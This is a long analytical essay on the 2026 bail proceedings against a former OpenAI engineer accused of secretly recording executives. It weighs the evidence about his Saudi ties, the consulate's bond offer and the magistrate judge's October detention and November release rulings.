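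The defense could point to one dated commitment in the United States, an interview for US citizenship that Alfozan had in November, according to Ortutay and Marcelo. People do not usually seek citizenship in a country they are about to leave for good, and a two-month absence does not normally harm an application, while one of more than six months can. But a two-month stay from October 12 would have lasted until about December 12, so he would have had to fly back during his leave or postpone the interview. If immigration officials set the date after he bought the tickets, the conflict means little. If he already knew the date, he either planned to interrupt the trip, which might explain the open return, or cared less about the interview than his lawyers suggested.

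The "Riyadh tasks" note is the strongest evidence on the other side. According to ABC News, the list included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. Alfozan last edited it on September 13, around the time he bought the tickets or soon after. A family might rent an apartment for two months, and a Saudi father might want a Saudi passport for his son wherever the family lives. A job for his wife is harder to fit into a short visit with a new baby. Her visitor visa does not allow her to work in the United States, and a job in Riyadh would have meant either that the family was moving or that the couple would live apart.

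Even so, the note does not show when they would move. Prosecutors say Alfozan told a Saudi contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, meaning until he fully owned the shares. He could have been using a two-month visit to prepare for a later move. He had thought about going home. WRGA reported that in a September podcast he recalled Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman advising young Saudis in Silicon Valley in 2016 to learn at the best companies and then take their knowledge back to the kingdom. He did not say when he would do so himself.

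Alfozan had not been charged with anything when he bought the ticket, so a plan to settle in Riyadh would not have been a plan to avoid trial. It would still matter to a bail judge, because his lawyers argued that his 15 years in the United States would keep him there. If his family was already looking for an apartment and a job in Riyadh, that connection was weakening before the FBI was involved.

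## The family's departure and the Saudi contacts

The "Riyadh tasks" note suggests that Alfozan was thinking about living in Saudi Arabia. In the October 18 detention memo, prosecutors argued that a foreign government was also willing to help him get there. He had "little incentive to remain in the United States," they wrote in a passage that Ortutay and Marcelo quote. They said he had savings from a decade of technology jobs, at least two Saudi bank accounts and "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government."

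Prosecutors listed Saudi support among the resources that would help Alfozan leave. The evidence for that support in press accounts of the memo is the plane tickets for his wife and son. According to One News Page's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of device plot linked to Saudi royal* (2026), prosecutors alleged that he "had Saudi backing", which could be misread to mean that Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder.

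The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so almost any Saudi defendant who gets home is probably out of an American court's reach. Under *Motamedi*, that alone cannot justify detention. Prosecutors therefore needed evidence of help that was specific to Alfozan, such as a Saudi official's spending on his family.

### Who bought which tickets

Alfozan's wife and infant son flew out on Saturday, October 10. A Saudi military official allegedly bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

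Reports conflict about who booked the family's original tickets for October 12. Ortutay and Marcelo write that Alfozan booked them himself and that Saudi officials bought replacements after his arrest. But The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that prosecutors claimed the Saudi government had booked the flights, and that a military official booked another after the first was canceled. If the government paid for the October 12 tickets, it was arranging Alfozan's travel before his arrest, and his lawyers were wrong to say that he had bought them.

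The first account is much better supported. ABC News, describing the same memo, also reported that Alfozan booked the October 12 flight and mentioned a Saudi payment only for the later one. The defense had told the court on October 16 that he bought the original tickets. Prosecutors filed their memo two days later and pointed to the replacement tickets, although a foreign government's purchase of the originals would have been one of the most damaging facts they could include. The Jerusalem Post published its story more than five weeks later and probably confused the two purchases. The official may instead have made two replacement bookings because the first fell through, which would explain the cancellation without contradicting the other reports.

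It is less clear who paid for the replacements. Ortutay and Marcelo refer to "a Saudi military official" and later to "Saudi officials", while ABC News describes a flight allegedly paid for by the Saudi government. The difference matters because an officer using his own credit card to help a friend's wife would not show that the state was supporting Alfozan. Press accounts do not give the official's name or post, or establish whose money he used. Prosecutors inferred government support from his position, and their word "appears" was suitably cautious. The inference became stronger when the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bond, since that offer came from the government itself.

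### Why his wife might have left so quickly

The official acted before the court unsealed the complaint on October 13, so he must have heard privately about the arrest, or at least that the family needed to leave. He could have learned this in an ordinary way, such as a call from Alfozan's wife or from a relative she had asked to contact him. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations also requires American authorities to tell an arrested foreigner that he may have his consulate notified. It lists helping citizens among a consulate's functions, and consulates help people in situations like that of Alfozan's wife, a mother on a visitor visa who was alone with a baby after her husband's arrest.

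Some details fit this explanation less well. A military official would not usually handle a consular problem, unless he was an attaché at the embassy or knew the family. She was also not exactly stranded, because she already had a seat on a Monday flight, but someone bought new tickets so that she could leave on Saturday.

She had not been charged and was free to leave. She may just have wanted to reach her relatives, but she may also have wanted to avoid the FBI, which had linked the questions about building a recorder to a chatbot account associated with her. Even if she had typed none of them, she had reason to worry about being blamed. Once she was abroad, prosecutors could no longer use an ordinary subpoena to make her appear, although federal law would have let her refuse to testify against her husband even if she had stayed.

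Alfozan was in custody when his wife left, and press accounts do not suggest that he arranged the new tickets, so her departure is little evidence of what he intended. It does weaken his ties to the United States. Motamedi's wife and parents lived near Los Angeles, which was a reason to expect him to stay, while Alfozan's wife and son are in Saudi Arabia, where prosecutors say he would flee.

The replacement tickets changed the family's plans by only two days, since all three had already planned to be in Saudi Arabia from October 12. The arrest mattered more because it separated Alfozan from his newborn son. He now has a strong personal reason to go to Saudi Arabia, whatever the official's motives were.

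Pernik told the court that Alfozan's wife was willing to come back and that her visitor visa was valid until 2033. That is a fairly weak answer, because a visa only lets her ask to enter at the border, where an officer can refuse her, and visitors are normally admitted for no more than six months at a time. She might also hesitate to return because investigators had questions about her account. If she had flown back with the baby before the hearing, the judge would have had much better evidence that the family meant to see the case through.

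### The messages from a member of the royal family

Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in "frequent communication" over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. According to ABC News, this person told him about an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia, repeatedly tried to recruit him and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the person wrote that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

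These messages are firmer evidence than the payment for the tickets, because prosecutors can quote Alfozan's own words. They document an attempt to hire him. The royal family has thousands of members, and many hold no government post, so the description does not establish that this person spoke for the state. In their November motion, prosecutors referred more broadly to his extensive communications with Saudi "government officials", in KQED's paraphrase. Prosecutors may have meant other people, or may have counted the same person as an official.

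Saudi recruiters would have had good reason to approach a Saudi citizen with an MIT education and a job at OpenAI, even if they had no interest in his employer's secrets. The kingdom launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025 and has been open about wanting to build an AI industry. Press accounts do not name the venture that the royal was promoting, and it may have had no connection with Humain.

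The reply "100" is weak evidence of a plan. It is easy to agree with a flattering message, particularly one from a person of high rank, and Alfozan could believe that Saudi Arabia needed him without having decided to move. But the reply is consistent with the September podcast in which he recalled the crown prince's advice to bring knowledge home. Prosecutors also said, according to Ortutay and Marcelo, that he was exploring other career opportunities in the kingdom. Together, these make it fairly likely that he expected to work there one day.

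The latest exchange that prosecutors mentioned took place on October 5, the day Alfozan allegedly looked behind the television and found the recorder gone. The two were in frequent contact, so a message that day would not be surprising, even though the timing looks bad. If Alfozan had written about the recorder or asked for help, prosecutors would very probably have quoted the message.

The apparent lack of messages after October 5 may help the defense more. Prosecutors wrote that the communication continued "as recently as" that date, which implies that investigators found nothing later. If Alfozan had just realized that OpenAI had the device and was counting on a royal contact to protect him, he would probably have exchanged messages with that contact between October 6 and his arrest on October 9. The gap weakens the idea that the two were planning an escape, but it is not conclusive, because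 he could have telephoned or deleted what he wrote.

The Jerusalem Post reported that in October Tse cited the WhatsApp messages as evidence that Alfozan was contacting Saudi officials and preparing to escape. The messages that ABC News quotes are about work and contain no plan to avoid a court. They show some interest in moving and make it more plausible that he would have a job in Riyadh, which would help him live there as a fugitive.

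### Waiting for the stock to vest

When the royal asked about leaving OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly replied, in one of the reported messages, that he would not leave until his stock vested.

The meaning of the message depends on which shares he had in mind. Technology companies commonly give employees their stock in stages over about four years. On that schedule, Alfozan, who joined in July 2025, would not have owned his whole initial grant until the middle of 2029. If he was waiting for all of it, the October trip was probably a long family visit during paternity leave, as his lawyers said. If he wanted only the first part, he might already have had it when he bought the ticket. Press accounts do not give the date of the message or the terms of his grant.

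On either reading, the message makes it harder to argue that he had already committed to the royal's venture, because the person had to keep asking and Alfozan kept putting the move off. The message also suggests that money was keeping him in California, which is less helpful to a defense based on 15 years of attachment to the United States.

OpenAI then dismissed him on October 9. An employee who loses his job ordinarily stops earning stock and forfeits any that has not vested, so Alfozan probably lost the reason he had given for staying. The message can therefore help him show that he did not mean to leave for good on October 12, but it can also hurt him on whether he would stay now. The second question matters more to a bail judge, who has to predict what a defendant will do after release. Prosecutors could concede that the October trip was a holiday and still argue that he had lost his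 main reason to come back.

Pernik argued that the prospect of citizenship gave Alfozan a reason to stay. He told Tse that his client was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream", a reference to the November naturalization interview. The arrest weakened that reason too, because applicants must show good moral character and immigration officials are unlikely to approve someone with a pending felony charge. But Alfozan could revive the application if a jury acquitted him, and he would almost certainly lose any chance of citizenship by fleeing. The same is true of his career in American technology companies, so he has something to gain from staying if he thinks he can win.

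### The bank accounts and RAED Ventures

The two Saudi bank accounts matter mainly because money in Riyadh would support Alfozan there, and an American court could not easily seize it. How much they matter depends on their balances, which news reports do not give. Pernik said that about $1 million in a US investment account was "almost the entirety" of Alfozan's assets, which would mean the Saudi accounts hold little.

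Prosecutors could test that claim, because permanent residents must report foreign accounts to the US Treasury in any year when the combined balance passes $10,000. Press coverage of the memo mentions no allegation that Alfozan failed to report his. Having the accounts is unremarkable for a Saudi citizen who visits the kingdom and has professional ties there.

According to Pernik, nearly all of Alfozan's wealth was still in the United States after his arrest, although he had allegedly spent weeks preparing to record executives and had a flight on October 12. Press accounts describe no large transfer to Riyadh in September, which would have looked like preparation to leave. Keeping the money in the United States counts in his favor, but only moderately, because he could have moved it once he was in Saudi Arabia.

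Alfozan's role as a venture partner at RAED Ventures gave him another connection to Riyadh. Venture partners usually work part-time, finding start-ups for a fund and advising them. The position could have given him contacts and perhaps income in the kingdom, which would have made it easier for him to settle there. It is weak evidence that he intended to move, since he took a job in San Francisco a few months after accepting it. Press accounts report no accusation against RAED and no evidence that he gave it any of OpenAI's information.

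The role fits one of the motives prosecutors suggested, since someone who invests in start-ups could profit from knowing what OpenAI planned to release. Al-Monitor reported that prosecutors wrote in the memo that he might have wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to aid a foreign government, or both. They had not chosen between these possible motives.

Their uncertainty weakens the comparison with *Townsend*, where the likely refuge was the country that had wanted the computers. If Alfozan was recording executives for his own business, Saudi Arabia would have no comparable reason to reward him. It might still protect him as a citizen or want him as an engineer, but prosecutors would need evidence of either.

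By late November, prosecutors had broadened their allegations, saying that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If true, this would show that he collected company material by means other than the recorder, but not that he collected it for Saudi Arabia. Engineers sometimes copy work files for convenience or to use in a later job, and the photographs could have had a private commercial purpose. The defense countered the broader allegations with the "no new evidence" admission that it attributed to prosecutors in its November motion.

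### How far Saudi help might go

Buying the family's tickets was a much smaller favor than Alfozan would need. His wife was free to travel and needed only a ticket. A defendant on bail who has given up his passport needs another travel document and a way out of the country before anyone notices he has gone. A friendly government can help in ways his savings cannot, by issuing its citizen a new passport through a consulate and arranging private transport.

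It is lawful and fairly routine for a consulate to help a family fly home. If officials helped a defendant escape from an American court, however, that would be a serious diplomatic offense, and any participant without immunity could be prosecuted. The help given to the family makes it somewhat more likely that Saudi Arabia would help Alfozan flee, mainly because it shows that an official knew about his situation and cared enough to act within a day. But it does not come close to showing that Saudi Arabia would take that larger risk.

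Saudi Arabia's interest in AI makes Alfozan valuable to it, but also gives it a reason to be careful about helping him escape. Its AI plans depend on advanced American chips, which it needs US export licenses to buy, and helping a man accused of bugging OpenAI could put those licenses at risk. Saudi officials might still decide that an experienced engineer was worth the risk, or that they could hide their part in an escape.

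The Saudi government did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the memo, One News Page reported on October 19. It could have identified the military official and said whether he had acted on instructions. It could also have helped Alfozan by saying, if the records supported it, that the official was a family friend or that the embassy routinely buys such tickets. The consulate instead wrote to the court offering money for Alfozan's bond.

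## The defense's first request for release and its refusal in October

The consulate's letter was part of the defense's first attempt to get Alfozan out of jail. Pernik began making his case in the press on October 14, and the defense filed a formal request on October 16. Pernik argued the request before Magistrate Judge Tse on October 19. Tse refused it, and one of his main reasons came from the letter.

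### What Pernik told the public and what a judge could use

Pernik spoke to Forlini the day after the Justice Department announced the case under a headline that began "Saudi National Arrested". He was also responding to senior officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had issued a statement that, according to Al-Monitor, suggested the case had national security implications, although the complaint did not allege spying. Pernik asked the public not to jump to conclusions from his client's national origin, which he said seemed to be "the focal point of attention" despite Alfozan's many years of living, studying and raising a family in the United States.

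That was a fair request to make of newspaper readers, but it did not address the question before Tse, which was whether Alfozan would come to court. Alfozan's origin was irrelevant to that question, but his citizenship was slightly relevant because a Saudi citizen can get a Saudi passport and has the right to live in the kingdom. Under *Motamedi*, Tse could consider citizenship as long as he did not treat it as decisive. Prosecutors also relied on particular messages, tickets and offers of money, and Pernik needed to answer each of them.

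Pernik's remark that the allegations were "wholly out of character" is closer to something a court can weigh, since the Bail Reform Act lists character among a defendant's characteristics. But bail depends on whether Alfozan would obey rules and keep promises to a court, which is only loosely related to whether he planted a recorder. Even an innocent man may panic and leave. Pernik had also only just taken the case, so his opinion of Alfozan was weak evidence.

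The defense strengthened its request to Tse two days later. According to Slashdot, it filed 46 letters of support from people including former colleagues at Meta, ten company founders and chief executives, and more than a dozen engineers and engineering managers. A judge may read such letters at a bail hearing, and people who have worked with someone for years can say whether he is reliable. But a person risks little by writing a letter, and reports of the October offer do not mention any of the 46 promising to pay if Alfozan fled.

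Pernik pointed out that prosecutors had charged only a breach of "a general federal recording statute." This reminded the public that Alfozan was not charged with espionage, and it supported the argument to the judge that he had less reason to flee than the headlines suggested. The maximum sentence is five years, but the likely sentence is shorter. Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, have long recommended about 4 to 10 months for a first offender convicted of illegal eavesdropping, or 10 to 16 months if he did it for commercial gain. The range can rise if the judge finds that he made the recording to help commit another crime, such as stealing trade secrets. Even so, Alfozan had much less reason to flee than the defendants in *Townsend*, who faced decades in prison.

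Prosecutors tried to counter this by warning Tse that their investigation "may result in additional serious charges", Al-Monitor reported. That is a weak reason to jail someone, because prosecutors could say the same of almost any unfinished investigation. But Alfozan could also read the filing, which gave him some reason to fear a longer sentence than the current charge would bring.

Pernik's other remarks in the interview were mainly for the public. He said that Alfozan had been proud to work at OpenAI, but Alfozan no longer had a job there to stay for. Pernik also said that the government should protect American technology in a way "consistent with our values and our laws", and he invoked the presumption of innocence. Tse had to respect that presumption, but it applies to every defendant, so it could not help him judge whether Alfozan would leave.

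### Alfozan's ties to the United States

Alfozan's lawyers told Judge Tse that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a son who was a US citizen. They also cited his citizenship interview, which was due in November.

Alfozan had been a resident longer than Motamedi, who had lived in the Los Angeles area for about nine years. But he had weaker family ties to the United States, and most of the people who vouched for him knew him through work. Professional friendships are a real tie, but a software engineer can maintain many of them from another country. Staying away from a wife and newborn child is much harder, and by October 19 Alfozan's wife and child were in Saudi Arabia.

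His son's citizenship therefore helped less than it might seem. It gives the boy a right to live in the United States, but Alfozan could not safely join him there if he became a fugitive. Over the next few months, where the baby was living probably mattered more to Alfozan than the baby's right to a U.S. passport.

Alfozan's permanent residence was of more definite value, because it let him stay in the country lawfully until trial. Another Saudi defendant had been kept in jail in Missouri because he lacked that right, according to the Associated Press' *Saudi man denied bond after $2M posted by govt*. He was a 24-year-old former student accused of hiring his roommate to kill a bar owner, and the Saudi government had put up $2 million for his bond. Because he had lost his student visa, the judge, Michael Wagner, ruled that no amount of money could guarantee that the US government would not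 deport him. Tse did not have that problem with Alfozan, who would leave only if he chose to.

### The conditions the defense offered

The defense proposed that Alfozan stay at home with a GPS ankle monitor, surrender his passport and other travel documents, and agree not to possess any covert recording or surveillance device. The last condition was meant to keep him from repeating the alleged offense and did nothing to reduce the risk of flight, which was the government's main ground for holding him.

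Home confinement was a substantial offer. A defendant on home confinement generally needs an officer's approval to go out, and the monitor raises an alarm if he leaves without it, so he would have only a short head start if he fled. But Alfozan would have returned to a home without his wife and child, and he would have had no job. Accounts of the proposal do not mention a friend or relative who would live with him and report to the court.

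Giving up his passport would have stopped him from boarding an ordinary international flight unless he got a replacement. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles, which was offering to pay for his release, was also the office best placed to issue one. A written promise from the consulate not to give him new travel documents would probably have helped him more than its money, but no account of the letter mentions one.

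The best part of the package was Alfozan's own money. Pernik said his client would put up about $1 million from a US investment account, nearly all he had. "Everything this man has he's willing to surrender," he told Tse, according to Ortutay and Marcelo. Losing his life savings would badly hurt someone who had just lost his job, and this money, unlike Mohan's in *Townsend*, was the defendant's own. Prosecutors would have had a harder time attacking the offer if it had included no other money.

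Pernik also offered that Alfozan's wife would return on her visitor visa, but a new detail at the hearing weakened that offer. The defense said the family had chosen its October travel date partly because of an immigration deadline for her, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026), which drew on a Fortune report. The deadline was probably the end of her permitted stay. If so, it gives an innocent reason for a flight around October 12. But a visitor who has just used up one long stay may have trouble persuading a border officer to admit her for another.

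### The hearing on October 19

The hearing lasted about an hour. Alfozan wore orange jail clothes and did not speak, which is normal because lawyers rarely want a client to answer questions so early in a case.

The defense had a good answer to one of the prosecutors' most striking allegations, that a Saudi military official had paid for the family's flight. The official was Alfozan's brother-in-law and had used his own money, his lawyer said, according to EconoTimes, which cites Fortune's report of the hearing. If this is true, the payment shows that a relative was worried and is almost no evidence about the Saudi state. The family tie would also explain how the official heard of the arrest so quickly and why he acted within a day. Family records and a card statement could confirm the lawyer's account, and reports of the hearing do not mention prosecutors disputing it.

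However, the explanation may not cover every ticket. Prosecutors alleged that the Saudi government had bought the wife and son a ticket for a flight a few days after the arrest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. Lawyers on both sides agreed that she left sooner. The government may therefore have paid for a flight that she never took, while her relative paid for the one she did. That would explain The Jerusalem Post's account of two bookings better than a mix-up by the newspaper would. Even so, a government ticket home for her would have been ordinary consular help.

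The defense also said the original trip was booked on September 13. Prosecutors say Alfozan last edited his "Riyadh tasks" note the same day, so he may have planned the whole visit then. If so, it is harder to treat the job for his wife as a vague idea for some later year, though he could still have meant only to look into it during the visit.

Tse's reported questions were mostly about money. Accounts of the consulate's offer differ. The defense had said in a court filing that the consulate would cover any bond the judge set. At the hearing, Fortune reported, defense counsel described a $1 million government guarantee. Prosecutors said the consulate had offered to work with a bail bond firm to help fund the release. These may be versions of one offer, with the consulate willing to pay whatever was needed and the defense suggesting $1 million.

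Tse questioned the broadest version of the consulate's offer, which was to pay any bail he set. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" he asked, according to The Jerusalem Post. He called that "problematic", said it looked like "a blank check", and summed up the consulate's position as "We're gonna pay whatever the court wants to make sure he gets out." Ortutay and Marcelo reported that he also asked whether Saudi Arabia would reimburse Alfozan if he fled and forfeited his own money.

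Tse then found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear and ordered him held without bail. That order also required him to conclude that no release conditions would be enough. His remarks about the consulate explain why he distrusted a bond, but not why home confinement, a monitor and a surrendered passport would also have failed, even combined with Alfozan's savings.

News coverage of the decision relies on what Tse said in court, not on a written order, so it is hard to tell how much weight he gave each piece of evidence. Bot Mutiny reported that he was concerned about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia in general, while The Jerusalem Post reported that he relied on the WhatsApp messages. If the consulate's money was the main obstacle, the defense could fix the problem by finding the money elsewhere, but a better bond would have made no difference if the messages were enough by themselves.

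Pernik told reporters that he was disappointed and said nothing more. The court set a preliminary hearing for November 6. Unless a grand jury had indicted Alfozan by then, a judge would decide at the hearing whether there was probable cause for the charge.

### What a repaid bond would cost him

A hypothetical example shows why Tse was worried about reimbursement, though nobody has produced evidence that Saudi Arabia promised to repay Alfozan. Suppose he deposits $1 million of his own money, flees to Riyadh, and the court keeps the deposit. Fleeing costs him $1 million if nobody repays him and $500,000 if a government repays half. If the government repays it all, fleeing costs him nothing, and the bond gives him no financial reason to come back.

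A judge who doubts that a bond is large enough can usually raise it. That does not work if someone else will cover the defendant's whole loss, because forfeiting $10 million then costs him no more than forfeiting $1 million. Alfozan did not have $10 million, so the consulate would have had to provide most of it from the start, and he would not have lost that share of his own money by fleeing.

If the consulate had used a bail bond firm, Alfozan would still have lost no money by fleeing unless he had guaranteed the bond himself. Such firms commonly charge 10% to 15% of the bond and promise the court the full amount. On a $1 million bond, the consulate might have paid $100,000 to $150,000. If Alfozan had fled, the firm would have owed the court $1 million and tried to recover it from whoever had guaranteed the bond.

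In reality, he would have had to guess whether Saudi Arabia would repay him. If he saw a 60% chance of full repayment and a 40% chance of none, his expected loss on a $1 million bond would be $400,000. If he put the chance of repayment at 20%, it would be $800,000. Most people would also fear the bad outcome more than these averages suggest, because they would lose nearly everything they own. The possibility of repayment therefore weakens a bond without making it worthless, and Tse still had to decide whether the weakened bond and the other conditions were enough together.

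The calculation also leaves out losses and risks that money could not easily offset. Failing to appear is a separate federal crime. For someone charged with an offense that carries five years, the penalty is up to five more, served after any sentence for the wiretapping. Alfozan would almost certainly lose his permanent residence and his American career, and he would risk arrest whenever he visited a country that extradites to the United States. He would be accepting all this to avoid a sentence that might be about a year, on a charge he might beat. I find this a stronger argument for release than the size of the bond, although a good job in Riyadh close to his wife and son would make up for some of what he lost.

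### Why the consulate's letter hurt, and how the defense could answer

The defense presumably thought a larger guarantee would reassure the court, as it often does with an ordinary surety. But a surety helps only if the defendant would hate to see that person lose the money, and it is hard to imagine that Alfozan would have stayed in San Francisco to save the Saudi government $1 million. A government guarantee was also less secure than cash deposited with the court. Federal law protects much of a foreign state's property from seizure, so a court might have struggled to collect if the consulate had refused to pay.

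The letter also damaged the good part of the offer, Alfozan's own $1 million. The defense had told Tse that the Saudi government would pay any sum to get Alfozan out of jail, so Tse could hardly be sure that it wouldn't reimburse Alfozan if he fled and lost the money. Without such evidence, the idea that a rich government might compensate a fugitive would be speculation, and it would apply to every Saudi defendant. Bot Mutiny reports that prosecutors cited the consulate's offer as a reason to think Alfozan would flee, and argued that the Saudi government was willing to support him with no strings attached.

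The letter also made up for a weakness in the prosecutors' evidence of Saudi support. His family's flight was a poor example of that support if his brother-in-law had bought the tickets.

The defense could reply that paying for a citizen's release is lawful, and the consulate did so openly, whereas rewarding him for running away would mean helping a fugitive in a case that American officials had already linked to national security. In the Missouri case, the Saudi government put up $2 million for a former student accused of a killing unrelated to technology, which suggests that it may simply pay for citizens in serious trouble abroad. If so, the letter is not evidence that Alfozan was useful to it. But a single earlier case cannot establish such a policy, and even if the policy existed, Tse's problem would remain, because a government that pays for everyone can afford to repay Alfozan too.

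Pernik could also have argued that the letter made secret help less likely. A government planning to smuggle Alfozan out of California would be unwise to write to the judge first, because everyone would suspect it if he disappeared. This argument has some merit, but the government's embarrassment would give the court nothing to collect if he fled, and the officials who wrote the letter might not be the ones who would arrange an escape.

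The most practical reply was to give up the Saudi money and look for sureties among Alfozan's friends. He had 46 people willing to write to a federal judge on his behalf. If 20 of them had each pledged $25,000, they would have put $500,000 at risk, and he would have had to betray them to flee. Saudi Arabia could have repaid them too, but only by sending money to people the FBI could easily question.

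The defense returned in November with a proposal close to this. Alfozan was to put up half of the $1 million bond that Tse then approved, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His own share was only about half of what he had offered in October. Tse had other reasons to reconsider by then, but he seems to have cared at least as much about the source of the money as about the amount.

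## The release on bond in November and the prosecutors' challenge

Tse's October order kept Alfozan in jail but let him ask again for release if the defense learned something new. Over the next five weeks he changed lawyers and a grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors did not bring the more serious charges they had warned of. On November 24 Tse agreed to release him on a bond backed by Alfozan's own money and by three friends. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail.

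### The indictment and the plea

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on Friday, November 6, before a magistrate judge in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. David W. Rizk, by then his lawyer, told the court that his client denied the only charge, intercepting oral communications. The court set the next appearance for November 17.

Reports of the plea do not give the date of the indictment, but the grand jury must have approved it between October 19 and November 6. On October 19 the court was still planning a preliminary hearing, which an indictment makes unnecessary. Federal law generally gives prosecutors 30 days from an arrest to obtain an indictment, so they had until about November 8.

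Prosecutors could have added charges in the indictment, but on November 6 Alfozan still faced the same single count as on the day of his arrest. This is some evidence that the investigation had not gone far, though prosecutors facing a deadline often indict on the charge they have ready and obtain a broader indictment later.

The plea does not commit Alfozan to a particular defense, and the government's evidence is still circumstantial. Some coverage makes it look stronger. A caption in KQED's December story describes footage from October 5 as showing Alfozan planting the recorder, but OpenAI had already found the device on September 30. The FBI alleges that he came back to look for it.

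The chatbot prompts help prosecutors explain why he would have come back. The Jerusalem Post quotes requests to "encrypt the SD card" and to "decrypt and recover recordings from the removed card". Whoever wrote them was apparently thinking of collecting the memory card by hand, which would have required another visit to the room. The prosecution still has to prove that Alfozan wrote the prompts.

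### Rizk's motion and the unfinished investigation

In his November motion for release, Rizk argued that prosecutors had admitted they had "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume the investigation was over, Bot Mutiny reported.

The admission, if Rizk described it fairly, does not show that Alfozan had no such dealings. "No new evidence" means that investigators had found nothing to add to what they had in October, which included the WhatsApp messages and the "Riyadh tasks" note. But if they had since found a message offering a Saudi official a recording, they would have had every reason to tell Tse. A person who passes information to a government usually has to communicate with it, and the FBI had been reading Alfozan's messages for at least five weeks.

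That makes the lack of progress fairly good evidence against the spying theory, though it is weaker because investigators could not see everything. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and an American subpoena is of little use for obtaining records held in Riyadh.

Prosecutors could fairly say that their investigation was unfinished, but this gave Tse little to weigh. An investigation can stay open for years, and a judge who jailed people because of what it might find would be relying on evidence that no one yet had. If prosecutors later found something, they could bring new charges and ask for a new detention hearing, but this would work only if Alfozan were still in the country.

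The later allegations about Dropbox uploads and photographed files are closer to a trade-secret case than anything in the original complaint. To prove that crime, prosecutors would have to show not only that Alfozan copied a confidential file, but also that it contained a trade secret, that he meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than OpenAI, and that he intended or knew that this would harm the company.

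Rizk also had to justify the second request with information that was new to the defense. An admission that prosecutors made after October 19 fits that rule well, but the three friends' help fits it less well because Alfozan had known them for a long time. Courts have often refused to treat help from a relative or friend as new when the defendant could have offered it at the first hearing. Rizk could reply that the defense didn't know it needed other sureties until that hearing, when it learned how much the Saudi offer troubled Tse.

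### "There is no spy story"

Tse ruled for Alfozan on Tuesday, November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying. "The government doesn't have that." According to AFP, which cited the New York Times, Tse reasoned that a case limited to intercepting oral communications did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

Tse was evidently talking about spying for a foreign government. The Jerusalem Post summarized his remark more broadly, saying prosecutors had not shown enough proof that Alfozan was "actually spying" on OpenAI. But hiding a recorder in an executive conference room is spying on a company in the everyday sense, and the grand jury had found probable cause to charge Alfozan with doing so. Tse also said "right now", which left prosecutors free to return with more evidence.

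Senior officials had encouraged a broader view of the case. Clayton, the intelligence director, said in October that the "serious situation" showed why winning the race to superintelligence was a national security matter. Tse, however, could act only on what prosecutors had presented to him.

The missing charges matter to bail mainly because they carry much longer sentences:

| Offense | What prosecutors would have to prove | Maximum prison term per count |
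|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications (the current charge) | He intentionally used a device, or tried to, to intercept private speech | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | He took or tried to take a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that the owner would be harmed | 10 years |
| Acting as an agent of a foreign government | He agreed to work in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |
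| Economic espionage | He took or tried to take a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |

Economic espionage also carries a fine of up to $5 million for an individual, twenty times the maximum for the current charge. Rizk's phrase "unregistered foreign agent" could also refer to the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which mostly covers lobbying, publicity and similar political work and has a maximum sentence of five years. But secretly collecting information for a government fits the ten-year offense in the table much better, and prosecutors charged the former Twitter employees with that offense.

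The maximum sentences for one count of each offense in the table would total 40 years if served consecutively. That is more than Motamedi faced and within the range the *Townsend* defendants faced. Actual sentences are usually far below such totals. The sentencing guidelines for theft of secrets depend heavily on the financial loss, so nobody can calculate a meaningful range for Alfozan without a figure for that loss.

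If Alfozan left jail on November 25, as The Jerusalem Post expected, he had been in custody for 47 days. A court would deduct those days from any prison term on the current charge. They amount to more than a third of a four-month sentence, the low end of the guideline range. His time in jail therefore slightly reduced the punishment he could avoid by fleeing.

Prosecutors would still have had to prove a serious risk that Alfozan would flee or obstruct justice if they had brought more serious charges, such as trade-secret theft, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent. None of these crimes is on the list that automatically allows prosecutors to ask for a detention hearing, and none carries a presumption against release.

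It is a little puzzling that the charge mattered so much to Tse in November, since he had considered the same charge in October. The spying theory may have made the Saudi consulate's open-ended offer look worse in October, because a government willing to pay any sum for an engineer accused of bugging OpenAI might have a special reason to want him back. After another five weeks without evidence of such a reason, the offer may have looked more like help for a citizen in trouble. Tse may also have expected in October that the "additional serious charges" would arrive soon. Neither explanation appears in his reported remarks, but both fit the change better than the five-year penalty for wiretapping, which was the same in both months.

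### The bond

At the October hearing, Tse acknowledged a risk of flight and added that the case would be over once Alfozan left, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), another summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He was right in practice, because a federal court cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present. If Alfozan reached Saudi Arabia, the charge would remain but could not be tried, so a judge can reasonably worry about even a modest chance of flight.

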